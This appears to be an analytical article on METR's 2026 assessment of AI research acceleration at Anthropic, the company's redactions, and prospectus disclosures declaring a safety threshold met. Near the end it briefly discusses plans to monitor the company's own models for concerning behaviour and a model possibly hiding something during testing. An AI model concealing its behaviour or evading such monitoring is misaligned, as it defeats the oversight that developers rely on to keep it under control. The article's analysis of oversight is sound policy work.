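| What if the data include other developers' models? | 1.4× |
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |
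| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% |

The 95 percent interval suggests that the acceleration is real, but it accounts only for statistical error within one method. Results across methods range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, which is a more worrying problem for using the index as a trigger. A company that could choose its method after seeing the results could put itself on either side of the threshold.

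METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Infobae notes that the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison. But further automation of research could make progress faster than the present trend implies.

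#### Does 1.9 meet the definition?

Whether a speed-up of 1.9 falls just short of the threshold depends on the baseline. The figure compares the recent pace with the pace before October 2025, but the policy also includes a comparison with how fast Anthropic would be progressing now if AI contributed little.

METR's other estimates allow a rough calculation. The pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, to 1.9 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, other causes account for 0.18, so Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate without AI. Double that pace is 2.36 times the old rate. On this strict reading, Anthropic was still well short of the threshold in October, although 2.36 is within METR's interval.

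The calculation assumes that the effects of the causes can be added together, and METR was very unsure about the 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic counted that period as its fastest sustained progress without AI, the baseline would rise and a doubling would be harder to reach.

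Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded the opposite. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". People with the same documents can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, even when they accept the same figure for the acceleration.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, which bears on the last of the policy's four conditions. It saw no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop the acceleration within 12 months. But it had changed its mind several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion. People still directed the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and was not yet independently making the most important contributions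 to training models.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

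Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

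Anthropic has a better argument for secrecy than most companies, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating, a detailed account of how to accelerate it could do harm. But McCandlish also admitted that the material was commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were made for safety and which for commercial reasons.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of a coming "intelligence explosion" who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more alarmed, agreed that the debate needed much more concrete evidence. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

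Others question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

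Readers have to take much of METR's finding on trust, though none of this suggests that it was wrong. The finding was also unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. To do this in the United States, a company must file a prospectus describing the risks to its business, and investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's passage on accelerating research.

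| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
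| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the final version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It kept the admission that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. That delay is a strong reason to use a forward-looking trigger.

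Zinner points out that the statements in the system card and the second amendment, which appeared a day apart, can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was not close to being able to replace the company's research staff. But the threshold can also depend on the pace of progress across many models, including ones that Anthropic has yet to finish.

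Even so, Anthropic took only 15 days to go from warning that it might miss an acceleration to declaring the threshold met. METR finished its work at the company three days after the first filing and published its findings five days before the last. Anthropic did not say whether METR's work influenced the decision, but said it was still assessing the data.

Anthropic made the announcement in the prospectus for its share sale, an odd place for it. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed the safety policy but not the share sale could easily have missed it. A prospectus is useful for this type of disclosure because a company has legal reasons to be frank in it. But its purpose is to inform investors, who may not need to know which safeguards follow from a finding, or when.

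### What the finding required

The policy attaches a set of plans to the threshold. They concern the security of Anthropic's research and the behaviour of its models, and Anthropic intends to have serious measures in place by the time it gets there:

- It plans to have "eyes on everything", meaning that it records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for threats. It will look for concerning behaviour by employees and by its own models.
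- It plans ambitious research on security.
- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, both by studying what happens inside them and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
- It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined.

Anthropic must describe its progress in its Risk Reports, which outsiders review. The monitoring is a sensible response to a danger Anthropic warned of in the prospectus, that people may find parts of the research process hard to understand and control as Claude does more of the work. A full record would at least let them investigate later.

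Anthropic has not committed to following the policy's stricter recommendations for the industry on its own, so the finding did not oblige it to stop or slow its research. On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. It had a list of plans but had not said publicly how far it had got with them.

A trigger based on expectation has a large advantage here over one that requires observation. Suppose the monitoring takes six months to build, and the trend takes six months to become clear after research doubles in speed. A company that waits for a clear trend before it starts building spends a year at double speed without the monitoring. A company that correctly predicts the doubling six months ahead can have the monitoring ready when the faster research begins. But Anthropic gets this benefit only if it starts building when it makes the forecast,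 and its pace was already close to double by October.

In November, Anthropic also delayed training its next models by six weeks, to January, and introduced a 14-day bar on new models doing AI research. The plans above call for neither step, so the finding alone does not explain why Anthropic took them. Dario Amodei had been urging developers since September to improve their models more slowly, which would have been reason enough for both steps.

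The six-week delay is modest because, at twice the old pace, it sets Anthropic back by at most the progress it used to make in 12 weeks, and by less if its staff keep improving their methods in the meantime. The 14-day bar acts more directly on the feedback loop, because a new model can't help build its successor during that time. Two weeks may be enough to run standard tests on a new model, but it is probably too short to investigate whether the model is hiding something.

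McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its analysis "in the coming weeks", covering where the company stood against its policy and what it was doing to strengthen safety and security. The Mythos 5.2 system card contained a similar promise about trends in acceleration. Anthropic had declared the threshold met before it published the analysis behind the decision.

### A forecast that outsiders cannot see

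Zinner points out that the disagreement over the August report concerned an acceleration that had already happened, so an outside evaluator could examine the data. The November finding, however, depends on a forecast. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them.

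This may matter less when a company announces that it has met a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, because the finding brings it extra work. But the share sale makes Anthropic's motives harder to read, because some investors would see faster research as a danger and others as a reason to buy.

A forecast that is too low is the larger problem. If a company expects its pace to stay below double, it has nothing to announce. The company doesn't wait for proof before making that judgment, but outsiders can't show that it was wrong until the benchmark scores arrive.

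People can make such errors in good faith. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If careful people outside the company can be this far below METR's later estimate, careful people inside it can be too, and they also have a commercial reason to hope that the threshold is some way off.

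Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check without publishing them immediately. Before each model finishes training, it could give METR a dated prediction, including the expected benchmark scores and the probability that the pace will double within a year. METR could publish the prediction after the model's release, when the scores would be public and of little use to rivals. After a few models, readers would know whether Anthropic's forecasts tend to be too low. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts for a future model, so it would mainly need to let METR publish them later.
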